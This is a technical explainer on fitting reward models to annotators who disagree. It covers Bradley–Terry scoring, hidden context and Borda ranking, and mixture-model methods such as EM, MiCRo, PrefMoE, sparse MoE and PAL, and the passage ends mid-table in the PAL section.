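# Reward models for people who disagree, built from mixture models and frozen foundation-model features

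## What is a reward model, and what is lost when one is fitted to people who disagree?

A reward model is a function that takes a prompt and an output, such as a question and a chatbot's answer, and returns one number, the score. Engineers fit the function to records of people's choices so that the outputs people preferred score higher than the ones they rejected. This method relies on most people being able to say which of two answers they like better, even when they could not write down what makes an answer good. Reward models became a standard part of training language models after OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022, as the middle step of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

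The usual method pools everyone's choices and fits one function to them. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, this assumes that annotators, the people who supply the choices, are interchangeable and that their conflicting answers are noisy readings of one common truth. The assumption is tolerable where people mostly agree, but when they want different things, the fitted function still gives each output a single score, which combines their conflicting preferences by a rule that nobody chose.

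### From comparisons to scores

A reward model is fitted to comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two outputs, and a record of which output a person preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on answers from many language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One answer reads "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions change, and suggests checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer, but the record does not show whether correctness, caution or length decided it.

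The Bradley–Terry model links such choices to scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs for the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function.

A score gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 4 gives 0.98. The gap equals the log-odds of the choice, ln(p / (1 − p)). Only differences between scores affect the probabilities, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. Gaps also add up, so if A leads B by 0.3 and B leads C by 0.3, A must lead C by 0.6.

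Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the training loss from this rule by maximum likelihood. For each comparison it is

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is 0.13 when the model scores the chosen output 2 points higher than the rejected one, 0.69 when it scores them equally, and 2.13 when it scores the chosen output 2 points lower. Training lowers the average loss over the dataset. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) states the assumptions behind the usual interpretation, which are that each output has one fixed utility for a given prompt and that each comparison comes from an annotator drawn at random from the population.

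Developers use the finished scores either to select outputs or to train the model that writes them. In best-of-n sampling, for example, the language model writes sixteen answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. In training, reinforcement learning changes the language model so that its answers earn a higher average score, minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. In the idealised solution, the new probability of an output is proportional to its old probability times e^(β·r), where r is the output's score and β sets how strongly the score affects the result. Halpern and colleagues warn that when β is large, a small difference in score can cause a large shift in probability.

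### Backbone, frozen features and reward head

Most reward models for text start from a backbone, a pretrained foundation model that turns a prompt and an output into a vector. A reward head, usually a single linear layer, then computes the score as a weighted sum of the vector's entries. Liu and colleagues list vector lengths of 768 for the small GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 8,192 for LLaMA 70B. Engineers often train the backbone and head together. If they leave the backbone unchanged and train only the head, the backbone's vectors are called frozen features, and the Bradley–Terry fit reduces to logistic regression on the difference between two feature vectors.

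In a toy case with three features instead of 4,096, output A has the feature vector (0.8, 0.1, 0.5), output B has (0.2, 0.6, 0.5), and the head has the weights (1.5, −0.5, 2.0).

- Score of A: 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 2.0 = 2.15
- Score of B: 0.2 × 1.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.00
- Gap 1.15, so the predicted probability of preferring A is 0.76

The last feature adds 1.0 to both scores and cancels, so this comparison gives no information about the last weight. If a user picks A, one gradient step of size 1 moves the weights to about (1.64, −0.62, 2.0), and the prediction rises to 0.79. If the user picks B instead, the step moves the weights to about (1.04, −0.12, 2.0). Two users who disagree about A and B therefore move the same few weights in opposite directions.

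This conflict is not inherent in the features. A second head with weights (−1.0, 0.9, 2.0) reads the same vectors and scores B above A, giving A a probability of 0.26. A linear head on a 4,096-number backbone has about 4,096 weights, compared with the backbone's seven billion, so keeping several heads adds very little to the model's size. This is most of the appeal of frozen features for people who disagree. However, the features must contain whatever the users disagree about, because no head can separate two outputs if the backbone gives them the same vector.

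A single linear head fitted on fixed features can also rank two outputs the wrong way round even when every annotator prefers the same one, according to a theorem by Ge and colleagues that Halpern and colleagues present. The head uses the same weights to score every pair, so when most comparisons depend on other features, the weights that fit the data best overall can misrank the unanimous pair. The theorem proves that such cases exist but doesn't establish how often they occur.

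### Tastes, errors and circumstances

Suppose one user picks a long answer and another picks the short one. They may have different tastes, which persist over time, so the first user, who likes detail, would pick the long answer again next week. Their circumstances may also differ in a way the prompt leaves out. For example, one may be writing a thesis while the other is reading on a phone, and these preferences would recur when the situations did. Or one of them may have made a random error by misreading, clicking carelessly or choosing arbitrarily between two answers that seemed equally good, and such an error is not tied to the person or the situation.

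Human annotators often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual labels in two human-annotated datasets. Annotators had opposed preferences on about 39% of the 10,000 pairs in MultiPref, which had four annotators per pair, and on 24% of the 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2, which had three to five. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and assigned one or more causes of disagreement to each. Length and level of detail were a cause in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, formatting in 20% and 32%, and prompts with more than one sensible reading in 20% and 22%. Mistakes in the outputs, which annotators can miss or weigh differently, were a cause in 14% and 24%.

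Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preference rather than annotator error, but the evidence for this is limited. The researchers assigned causes to the disagreements by reading the pairs themselves, and they agreed with each other only moderately (Cohen's kappa just under 0.6). Disagreement between annotators also does not show whether any of them would give the same answer if asked again.

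A more direct test is to ask the same people again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants repeat their judgments after three days. They took the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, where random choices would match 50% of the time, and in only 17 of 29 where their original preference had been slight. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, cite a study of four language tasks in which annotators answered inconsistently about a quarter of the time. So a fair part of the apparent disagreement between people may come from individuals answering inconsistently, though someone whose purpose changed during the three days would also count as inconsistent.

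The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Xu and Jurgens divide sources of disagreement into systematic variation, which a model can learn, and random variation, which it cannot. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) separates annotator error from cases where the data hold too little information to settle the label. Retraining or filtering the annotators helps only with the first. A reward model averages tastes away if it treats them as errors, and it will find groups of people who do not exist if it mistakes errors for tastes. Bradley–Terry allows for some inconsistency, but *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) argues that when attention varies between evaluators, the fitted scores can be wrong even with unlimited data. It reports that how steeply choices follow the reward gap varies sixfold between evaluators.

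### Hidden context, and what a single fit ranks by

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) introduced the idea of unstated circumstances to this literature. It defines hidden context as any information that affects people's feedback but that the reward model does not get as input. This includes unstated circumstances, the annotator's identity, random noise, and the labelling instructions, since a function that receives only the prompt and output cannot distinguish between them.

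They give each output a utility u(a, z), where a is the output and z is the hidden context. The data contain only the probability that a beats another output b, averaged over z. They then prove that a Bradley–Terry fit to such data ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each output by its average probability of beating another output drawn from the comparison set.

In Halpern and colleagues' proof, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is zero at the minimum, so each output's average predicted win probability equals its average observed one. The observed average is the Borda count. The predicted average increases with the output's score, so ranking outputs by score gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count. This holds with unlimited comparisons and a score that can be set independently for every output. A head on shared features matches the Borda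 order only approximately, as the unanimity failure shows.

Borda count ranks answers by how often they win comparisons and ignores how much each win matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, American aid for students from low-income families. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 80% of customers lose 1 unit of utility from the information and 20% gain 10. The average customer gains 1.2 units, but the answer with the information wins only a fifth of its comparisons against the answer without it, so the fitted reward model ranks it lower. Borda count and average utility give the same ranking when hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every output. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can recover the order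 of average utilities from comparisons alone.

Their test on real annotators uses Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, where raters judged one part for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. The pooled data don't record which instruction the raters were given, so that instruction is the hidden context. The researchers measured how often a reward model scored a harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt (one built to trick a chatbot) above a safe answer. The model fitted to the helpfulness part did so for 52.4% of prompts, and the model fitted to the pooled data did so for 25.1%. The model fitted to the harmlessness part did so for 3.7%, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness.

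As a diagnostic, they fitted a spread of scores for each output instead of one number. The visible text explained 0.89 of the variation for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined, which showed that something was missing. The test is clean but easy, because the experimenters knew which two instructions they had mixed.

### Three outputs and two types

A small example shows what is lost by pooling. A type is an unobserved group of users who share one reward function. Type 1, which makes up 60% of people, scores A above B by 2 and B above C by 2, so it scores A above C by 4. Type 2, the other 40%, has the opposite scores. The last column of the table gives the best single Bradley–Terry fit when all pairs appear equally often.

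| Pair | Type 1 | Type 2 | Everyone pooled | Best single fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.576 | 0.558 |
| B over C | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.576 | 0.558 |
| A over C | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.596 | 0.615 |

The log-odds of 0.576 are 0.307. Reward gaps add under Bradley–Terry, so the log-odds for A over C should be twice that, or 0.61, but the pooled figure of 0.596 has log-odds of only 0.39. One model can match any single pair but not all three. The best fit misses each pair by just under two percentage points.

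That misfit is small and would be easy to overlook in real data. The loss that matters is in predicting each person's choices. Pairwise accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the model scores the preferred output higher. The single fit's accuracy is 58% overall, with 91% for type 1 and 9% for type 2. A model given each person's type would reach 91% for both. The training loss per comparison is 0.69 for a coin toss, 0.68 for the best single fit, and 0.27 for the model given the types. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, prove a more general result for mixture models, in which each comparison comes from one of several unobserved types. They show that the loss of a single Bradley–Terry model has a lower bound, however flexible its reward function, and that this bound rises as the types' preferences move apart.

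The pooled column does not even show that two types exist. Let everyone belong to type 1 and press the wrong button 40% of the time, and the same three probabilities come out. Or let everyone want A-like outputs on 60% of occasions and C-like outputs on the rest, and they come out again. Different tastes, random error and unstated circumstances are indistinguishable here until somebody records who answered. Ask the same person about A and B twice: with two lasting types the answers agree 79% of the time, and with independent errors or shifting occasions they agree 51% of the time. (The 68% from the ten real participants lies between the two, for whatever a comparison between them and a toy example is worth.)

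The Borda counts are 0.586 for A, 0.500 for B and 0.414 for C, so the single fit adopts type 1's order outright. It would do so even if type 2 cared twice as much. With gaps of 4 and 8 for type 2, the average score favours C, yet A still wins 54% of comparisons with B and 59% with C. (This takes a unit of score to mean the same for both types, which is debatable, since a larger gap may only mean that a type answers more consistently.)

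Using the scores then strengthens the preference for A. Best-of-n sampling over these three outputs returns A every time. Reinforcement learning from a model that gives each output a probability of one third raises A to 41% when β is 1 and to about 90% when β is 10. Many teams also take a majority vote on each pair before fitting, which here changes 0.576 to 1 and removes type 2 from the data.

In practice, reward models can favour one output more strongly than the best fit in the table does. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found that they favoured one output about as strongly on pairs where annotators disagreed as on pairs where annotators agreed, even when the training data kept every annotator's label.

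### Describing a population, predicting a person, protecting a minority

The right repair depends on what the model is for. Someone who wants to describe a population needs to know the proportion of each type of person and what each type prefers, for example two types, split 60 to 40, with opposite scores. They can test the model by checking whether it correctly predicts the share of people who prefer each option in new pairs, without knowing which type a given user belongs to.

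Predicting one person's choices, unlike describing the population, requires enough comparisons under that person's identifier to place them among the types. The test is how accurately the model predicts that person's other choices. A model that gives everyone a 0.576 probability of preferring A to B describes the population perfectly on that pair, but it mispredicts the choice of about two people in five.

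Protecting a minority requires deciding how to weigh the types' preferences as well as predicting them, because everyone often has to receive the same output or the same trained model. If each type's scores are centred on zero, A is worth 2 to type 1 and −2 to type 2, B is worth 0 to both, and C is worth −2 to type 1 and 2 to type 2. A rule that maximises the score of the worst-off type (the max-min objective) then selects B, which neither type ranks first and which the single fit would never choose. This result depends partly on the centring. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores within a type, so whoever applies such a rule has to set the common zero point, and a different zero point can change the winner.

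## How can a mixture model find groups of annotators in comparison data?

A mixture model estimates the types of annotators from their choices, because comparison data do not record them. Given a number of types, K, fitting the model means searching for the reward functions and population shares that make the recorded choices most probable.

Engineers could run ordinary Bradley–Terry training on each type's comparisons if they knew everyone's type, and they could work out each person's type with simple arithmetic if they knew the reward functions. They know neither at the start, so expectation-maximisation (EM), the standard algorithm for mixture models, begins with a guess and alternates between these two calculations.

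### The likelihood, and how EM raises it

Let π_k be the share of users who belong to type k, and let p_k(i) be the probability that type k gives to the choice recorded in comparison i:

p_k(i) = σ(r_k(chosen) − r_k(rejected)).

If a user belongs to type k, the probability of that user's whole record is the product of these terms. Nobody knows the type, so the model averages the products over the types:

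P(record of user u) = Σ_k π_k · Π_i p_k(i).

The sum runs over the K types and the product over u's comparisons. Multiplying this quantity across users gives the likelihood of the dataset. EM then works as follows.

1. Choose starting shares and reward functions. The functions must differ between types, because two identical heads receive identical updates and never separate.
2. In the expectation step, compute the posterior probability that each user belongs to each type: q_uk = π_k Π_i p_k(i) / Σ_j π_j Π_i p_j(i).
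3. In the maximisation step, set π_k to the average of q_uk over users, and refit r_k to everybody's comparisons, giving those of user u the weight q_uk.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the likelihood stops rising.

With frozen features and linear heads, the refit in step 3 is a weighted logistic regression, which is cheap.

No round can lower the likelihood. Write P_k for the product of a user's p_k(i). For any weights q_k that sum to 1, Jensen's inequality gives

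ln Σ_k π_k P_k ≥ Σ_k q_k ln(π_k P_k / q_k),

and the two sides are equal when q is the posterior. The expectation step therefore brings the right-hand side up to the log-likelihood, and the maximisation step raises the right-hand side, which pushes the log-likelihood up by at least as much. EM can still stop at a local peak, so it's usual to run it from several starting points.

Suppose four users each choose three times between an A-like and a B-like output. Users 1 and 2 pick A every time, user 3 picks A once, and user 4 never picks A. EM starts with two slightly different types of user and gives them equal shares.

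| Round | Type 1 picks A | Type 2 picks A | Posterior for type 1, users 1 and 2 | User 3 | User 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The small initial difference grows until the users fall into two clear groups. Type 1's probability approaches 1, but reaching it would need an infinite score gap, so engineers penalise large weights or stop early. EM would also have returned two types if all four users had chosen at random, because the number of types was set to two.

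### One type per user, or one per comparison

The likelihood above attaches the type to the user. Some models instead draw a new type for every comparison:

P(dataset) = Π_i Σ_k π_k p_k(i).

The product now sits outside the sum, which changes what the model can learn about a person. In a simple example, two types are equally likely and a user has made three choices. Type 1 gives those choices probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and type 2 gives them 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. With a user-level type, the model combines evidence across the choices by multiplying their probabilities. The products are 0.504 for type 1 and 0.048 for type 2, so the posterior for type 1 is 0.91. With comparison-level types, the posteriors for type 1 are 0.82, 0.67 and 0.54, one for each choice.

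Suppose the same user sees a fourth pair, on which type 1 would pick the first output with probability 0.9 and type 2 with probability 0.2. The user-level model puts the probability that the user picks the first output at 0.84, while the comparison-level model puts it at 0.55, the same as before the user had answered anything.

The comparison-level version does even worse on the four users in the table, because it can use only the fact that A won 7 of 12 choices. From the same starting point, it stops after one round with types that pick A 68% and 48% of the time. These rates average to 7/12, but so do those of countless other pairs of types, and the version arrived at this pair only because of the starting guess. Real datasets contain many different comparisons scored by the same heads, which narrows the possibilities, though this example doesn't show by how much.

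Comparison-level types make sense when a person's preferences shift with circumstances. They are also the only option if a dataset doesn't record who answered. But they group judgments, and those groups need not correspond to any group of annotators.

### Hard clusters of simulated users

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) groups users into types with a simpler form of EM. The algorithm assigns each user entirely to the type whose reward model gives the highest probability to that user's choices. It then retrains each type's reward model on its members' comparisons, and repeats both steps.

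This is called hard clustering. A user with a posterior of 0.51 counts as fully as one with 0.99, so when users have made only a few choices, wrong assignments feed into the next round of training. The assignment step also ignores the shares π_k, treating all types as equally common.

In the test, GPT-4 played the annotators, following prompts that described what each group liked. Each of three datasets mixed 30 training users from one group with 30 from another, and the experimenters set the algorithm to find two clusters. After the fourth round, every user was in the right cluster. This was an easy test because the groups were equal in size, the number of groups was known, and the experimenters had written the groups' tastes to differ.

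Finding the clusters is useful because a single reward model can predict a minority group's choices poorly. In the same simulation, a single model trained on equal numbers of users from two groups predicted the second group's choices with 70.4% accuracy. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, accuracy for the second group fell to 42.0%, below chance.

### MiCRo: many heads and a router

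The method that Shen and colleagues call MiCRo does not need user identifiers. Its backbone is GRM-Llama3.2-3B, an open model with three billion parameters that its developers had already trained as a reward model. MiCRo leaves the backbone frozen and adds K linear heads, along with a router, a small neural network with 128 hidden units that reads the prompt and outputs one weight per head. The weights f_k(x) for a prompt x sum to 1, and the model is

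P(chosen beats rejected | x) = Σ_k f_k(x) · σ(r_k(x, chosen) − r_k(x, rejected)).

So the model assigns types to comparisons, and the share of each type depends on the prompt. Shen and colleagues train the heads and router by gradient descent instead of full EM. The two methods are closely related because the gradient for head k is its ordinary Bradley–Terry gradient multiplied by the posterior probability that head k produced the choice.

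The types here are attributes of the answers, such as correctness or humour, rather than people. The two main datasets, HelpSteer2 and RPR, contain judgments of pairs of answers on several attributes. Shen and colleagues turned the verdict on each attribute into a separate comparison and pooled all the comparisons without the attributes' names, so the heads had to recover the attributes from the pooled data.

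The training loss includes an entropy regulariser, 0.5 · Σ_k f_k(x) ln f_k(x), averaged over the training prompts, to keep the router from assigning all the data to one head. This term is lowest when all heads have equal weight. With the ten heads used for RPR, putting all the weight on one head raises the loss by 1.15 compared with spreading it evenly, while predicting 50% on every comparison gives a Bradley–Terry loss of only 0.69. The regulariser therefore strongly discourages the router from relying on a single head for any prompt.

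Prompts alone rarely make clear what their authors want, so a second stage trains the router on prompts that come with a written context. One RPR context, for example, is a request for "clear and easy-to-follow instructions for implementing the design". The heads stay fixed in this stage, and the router learns from about 50 labelled comparisons per attribute, or 250 in total for HelpSteer2 and 450 for RPR.

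For each labelled comparison, an algorithm called Hedge computes target weights for the heads:

new weight of head k ∝ old weight × p_k^(1/τ),

where p_k is the probability that head k gave to the recorded choice and τ is a temperature. The router then trains to predict these targets from the prompt and context. At τ = 1 the targets are the EM posteriors. Shen and colleagues set τ to 0.001 or 0.0001, which makes Hedge behave very differently. If two heads start with equal weight and give the choice probabilities of 0.80 and 0.79, their targets are 0.503 and 0.497 at τ = 1, but at τ = 0.001 the first head gets about 290,000 times the weight of the second. Each comparison in effect goes to a single winning head, and the router's final weights reflect how often each head wins for a given kind of context.

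Once trained, the router can serve someone who has never compared two outputs, provided that person writes down what they want.

### MiCRo's results

The table gives pairwise accuracy averaged over attributes. The "users" in these tests are written criteria. The static mixture is a comparison-level mixture with the same weights for every prompt.

| Training data | Test data | Single head | Static mixture | MiCRo |
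|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer2 | 0.763 | 0.760 | 0.783 |
| RPR | RPR | 0.659 | 0.784 | 0.822 |
| HelpSteer2 | RPR | 0.775 | 0.784 | 0.813 |
| preference-700K | RPR | 0.800 | 0.790 | 0.811 |

The 16-point gain on RPR depends on a very weak baseline. The single head trained on RPR scored 33% on scientific rigour and 42% on factual accuracy, both worse than guessing. A single head trained on preference-700K, a large collection of general preference data, scored 80.0% on the same test, so changing the training data alone recovers most of the gain. When MiCRo also trains on preference-700K, it leads by one point. The RPR test has 699 comparisons, so an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

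On HelpSteer2, MiCRo's average gain was two points. It did better on helpfulness, correctness and coherence but worse on complexity and verbosity. With an 8-billion-parameter backbone, the average gain fell to 0.8 points on HelpSteer2 but stayed above 20 on RPR.

I would not lean on the static-mixture figures for RPR.

The mixture's scores are identical on all nine attributes whether it was trained on RPR or HelpSteer2, which suggests a copying error. With the larger backbone, the static mixture trained on RPR scored only 0.606. Shen and colleagues present this baseline as the approach of *MaxMin-RLHF*, but it has no user-level types, so it does not test that method's clustering.

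MiCRo's headline scores are higher still, at 0.921 on RPR and 0.811 on HelpSteer2, but Shen and colleagues got them by measuring every head on every attribute of the test set and keeping the best head for each attribute. The router's scores of 0.822 and 0.783 are the fair ones to use, because a deployed model doesn't have the test answers it would need to choose heads this way, and the single-head baseline has only one head.

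The mixture did separate opposing criteria. On RPR, one head scored 100% on clarity and 33% on creativity, while another scored 28% and 90%. Reweighting the heads directly with 16 labelled test comparisons per attribute raised RPR accuracy to 89.7%, so the heads contain useful distinctions that the router fails to use.

### What the lower bound compares

Shen and colleagues justify the mixture with their theorem about single Bradley–Terry models. For any single reward function r, it states that

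loss(r) ≥ 2ρK · E_x[Var_k(m_k(x))] + H.

Here ρ is a lower bound on every type's share, m_k(x) is type k's average preference probability over pairs of outputs for prompt x, Var_k is the variance across types, and E_x is the average over prompts. H is the entropy that remains in the choice once the type is known. An ideal predictor that is told each choice's type has a loss of H, so the theorem measures how far a single model falls short of that predictor.

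The same bound applies to a mixture that does not know the user's type, so the proof does not show that such a mixture would do better than a single model. The proof uses only the fact that a single model makes the same prediction whatever the type, and this mixture also makes one prediction per comparison, by averaging the types' probabilities. In the earlier example with three outputs and two types, a perfect mixture that did not know the types would lower the loss of the best single fit by less than 0.001, compared with 0.41 if it knew them.

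The theorem's variance term is also flawed because the variance between types is always zero. The theorem assumes that both outputs come independently from the same language model, so the orders (A, B) and (B, A) are equally likely. A type's probabilities for these two orders sum to 1, so every type's average is exactly 0.5. Computing the variance for each pair before averaging over pairs fixes this, and the rest of the proof still works.

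A mixture therefore needs evidence of the user's type to achieve the gain the theorem describes. That evidence can be the user's earlier choices, as in *MaxMin-RLHF*, or a written context, as in MiCRo's second stage. A router that reads the prompt may also improve accuracy even if every annotator has the same taste, because several heads with varying weights can represent a more complicated function than one linear head.

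### When one head takes everything

Heads can collapse during training. A head that fits the data slightly better at first receives larger posteriors, so it gets more of the training signal and improves faster, until the others have almost no data.

*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a mixture model to robot control, where annotators compare two recordings of a simulated robot's movements. It uses four reward modules, called experts, and a router that weights them for each recording. To keep the weight spread across experts, it adds the penalty Σ_k (ḡ_k − 1/K)², where K is the number of experts and ḡ_k is expert k's average weight over a training batch. Without the penalty, one expert dominated within the first 1,000 of 10,000 training epochs.

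This penalty is less strict than MiCRo's. If the router in a two-expert model sends half the recordings entirely to expert 1 and half entirely to expert 2, each expert has an average weight of 0.5 and the penalty is zero, but MiCRo's regulariser would penalise each of those decisions.

The main comparison was with PrefMMT, which is the same model with one expert. Yuan and colleagues trained robot policies on the learned rewards and measured how well the robots performed:

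- On six locomotion tasks, with labels from 100 crowd workers, the average score rose from 77.4 with one expert to 84.3 with four.
- On two maze tasks, it rose from 48.6 to 55.0.
- On five manipulation tasks, with labels from ten annotators, success rose only from 73.4% to 74.6%, and PrefMMT did better on two of the five.

In a separate test, the two models performed about equally with labels from ten annotators, and the gap between them widened as the number of annotators grew to 100. This fits the idea that more experts help when annotators disagree more. However, the discussion describes PrefMMT as ahead on the medium-sized maze, which contradicts the results table, where PrefMoE leads by 65.1 to 60.4.

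PrefMoE is also not a mixture of types in the sense used above. It ignores who supplied each label, and it averages the experts' scores before applying the Bradley–Terry rule, whereas a mixture applies the rule to each expert's scores and then averages the probabilities. Suppose two equally weighted experts give score gaps of 6 and −1. A mixture gives a probability of 0.63 that the first option is preferred. Averaging the scores gives a gap of 2.5 and a probability of 0.92, because the larger gap dominates the average. PrefMoE's gains with real annotators therefore support using a more flexible reward function, but they don't show that it found groups of people.

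### When the heads duplicate each other

A mixture model can use its heads evenly even when some of them have learned similar preferences. MiCRo's five HelpSteer2 heads fell into roughly two groups. Three favoured helpfulness and correctness, and scored within about three points of each other on every attribute. The other two favoured complexity and verbosity, and scored close to each other on most attributes.

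Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, kept MiCRo's architecture and changed only the training objective. They added three terms to the mixture loss:

- A sparsity term lowers the entropy of the weights for each prompt, so the router commits to a few heads.
- A balance term raises the entropy of the average weights over a batch, so that all heads are used.
- A diversity term penalises the squared correlation between the score gaps of different heads.

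The sparsity term has the opposite effect to MiCRo's regulariser. When Wang and colleagues retrained MiCRo on SHP, a dataset of preferences between Reddit answers, its router gave nearly equal weight to all five heads on every prompt. The average correlation between heads was 0.53, compared with 0.01 under their new objective, sparse MoE (mixture of experts).

Their ablation, with one training run per setting, shows why the sparsity, balance and diversity terms are all needed. Sparsity without balance sent every prompt to one head, and the weights were uniform when balance was used without sparsity. Using sparsity and balance without diversity spread the prompts across the heads, but the heads remained near-copies, with a correlation of 0.78. One stronger sparsity setting caused a collapse even with all three terms.

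The new objective slightly reduced accuracy on general preferences. On SHP, sparse MoE scored 70.2%, compared with 72.6% for MiCRo and 70.7% for a single head. On preference-700K, it scored 83.8%, compared with 84.7% for MiCRo and 83.5% for a single head.

The benefit appeared when Wang and colleagues adapted the router to new criteria, using Hedge and 50 labelled comparisons for each of seven RPR attributes. With heads trained on preference-700K, sparse MoE rose 25.8 points to 72.1%, while MiCRo rose 9.4 points to 53.3%. A single head scored 45.2%, far below what Shen and colleagues reported for a similar baseline on the same attributes. The two evaluations evidently differ, so their gains are not comparable.

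The advantage also depends on the training data. With heads trained on LMArena, a different preference dataset, sparse MoE scored 79.2%, compared with 78.7% for the same architecture without the three terms and 80.0% for HyRe, which reweights an ensemble of reward models. On five simulated users, each a weighted blend of ten reward models, sparse MoE scored 94.1% after adaptation, compared with 92.6% for MiCRo and 92.4% for a single head. None of these adaptation tests used real people.

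The heads found by sparse MoE mostly correspond to kinds of prompt, because the router receives only the prompt and no information about the annotator. On preference-700K, one head specialised in competition mathematics, another in summarising a supplied text, and several in harmful requests. Some duplication remained, as the router activated two of the heads for harmful requests on almost the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.96.

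### Choosing the number of types

*MaxMin-RLHF* did not have to choose K, the number of groups, because the experimenters knew there were two. In real data the number is unknown, and setting K too low has different consequences from setting it too high. If K is too low, each head averages conflicting preferences, as a single reward model does. On RPR, Shen and colleagues found that five heads were too few, and that the accuracy of the best heads levelled off as they added more.

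Extra heads are less harmful to the first stage, but they make the second harder because the router needs more labelled contexts to tell them apart. Shen and colleagues suggest starting with a larger K and merging heads whose predictions are highly correlated on held-out comparisons. Wang and colleagues tried 10 to 50 heads on preference-700K. The router's weights best matched plain-language descriptions of the heads at K = 30, but each head's accuracy advantage on its own prompts fell steadily as K increased. The best K therefore depended on whether they wanted heads that were easy to describe or heads that judged differently.

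## How does the PAL method describe each person by a few weights on shared prototypes?

PAL, short for pluralistic alignment, learns a few prototypes, which are reference tastes shared by the whole population. It describes each person as a blend of these prototypes, such as 75% of one and 25% of another. A mixture model with user-level types instead assumes that each user belongs to exactly one type, even when the data leave it unclear which. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) bases the method on a psychological model of choice from 1950, in which people prefer whatever is closest to their ideal.

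### The ideal point model

The psychologist Clyde Coombs developed the ideal point model, which suits choices where more isn't always better. As Tversky explains in *Clyde Hamilton Coombs* (1992), people usually prefer a moderate level of temperature or risk and differ over what that level is, whereas most people want more money and less pain. Coombs placed people and options in the same space. Each person's ideal point is the position of the option they would like best, and they prefer A to B if A is closer to that point.

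Suppose three answers to a question are one, two and three paragraphs long. A linear head that receives only the length must rank the shortest or the longest first, because its score rises or falls steadily with length. It therefore can't represent a person whose ideal point is two paragraphs, who would rank the middle answer first.

Sharing a space also rules out some preferences. Tversky gives the example of an election in which the candidates differ only along a line from left to right. With three candidates, the model allows only four of the six possible rankings. Nobody can rank the centre candidate last, because no point on the line is closer to both outer candidates than to the centre one. Because of this restriction, people's rankings can reveal the candidates' order along the line even if nobody knew it beforehand, as Coombs showed.

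Some voters may still prefer both extremes to the centre, and a model needs a second dimension to represent them. If the line is bent into a U with the centre at the bottom, an ideal point far enough above the opening is closer to both ends than to the centre. The choice of space therefore matters as much as the positions of the ideal points, and PAL has to learn both.

To get probabilities, the model uses the negative squared distance as the score in the Bradley–Terry rule:

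r(x) = −‖x − a‖²

P(A preferred to B) = σ(‖B − a‖² − ‖A − a‖²).

Here a is the person's ideal point and ‖·‖² is squared distance.

### PAL-A: ideal points made from prototypes

Fitting a separate ideal point for each user in a backbone's feature space would mean estimating thousands of numbers per person. Raw distances between backbone vectors may also be a poor guide to taste, because two answers can have very different vectors for reasons that no reader cares about. PAL-A, one of the method's two variants, deals with these problems by learning two things from everybody's comparisons:

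- a map f, usually a small neural network, which moves the backbone's vectors into a space where distance matches preference
- K prototypes, p_1 to p_K, which are points in the original feature space.

Each user u then has K weights, w_u1 to w_uK. None is negative and they sum to 1. The user's ideal point is the weighted average of the prototypes, and the score of output x for prompt c depends on its distance from that point after both have passed through f:

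a_u = Σ_k w_uk · p_k

r_u(x, c) = −‖f(x, c) − f(a_u)‖².

Chen and colleagues leave out the minus sign, so in their equations the preferred output has the lower "reward". They also treat lower scores as better in the second variant, PAL-B, although its score is a similarity. Reversing the signs makes higher scores better in both variants without changing any predictions.

For example, let f leave every vector unchanged, and let the two prototypes be (1, 0) and (0, 1). A user with weights (0.75, 0.25) has the ideal point (0.75, 0.25). The user compares output A at (1, 0.2) with output B at (0.2, 1).

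- Squared distance to A: 0.25² + 0.05² = 0.065
- Squared distance to B: 0.55² + 0.75² = 0.865
- Gap in A's favour: 0.865 − 0.065 = 0.80, so the user prefers A with probability 0.69

Swapping the weights reverses the gap, and the probability falls to 0.31. The table gives the result for five users.

| User weights | Gap in favour of A | Probability of preferring A |
|---|---|---|
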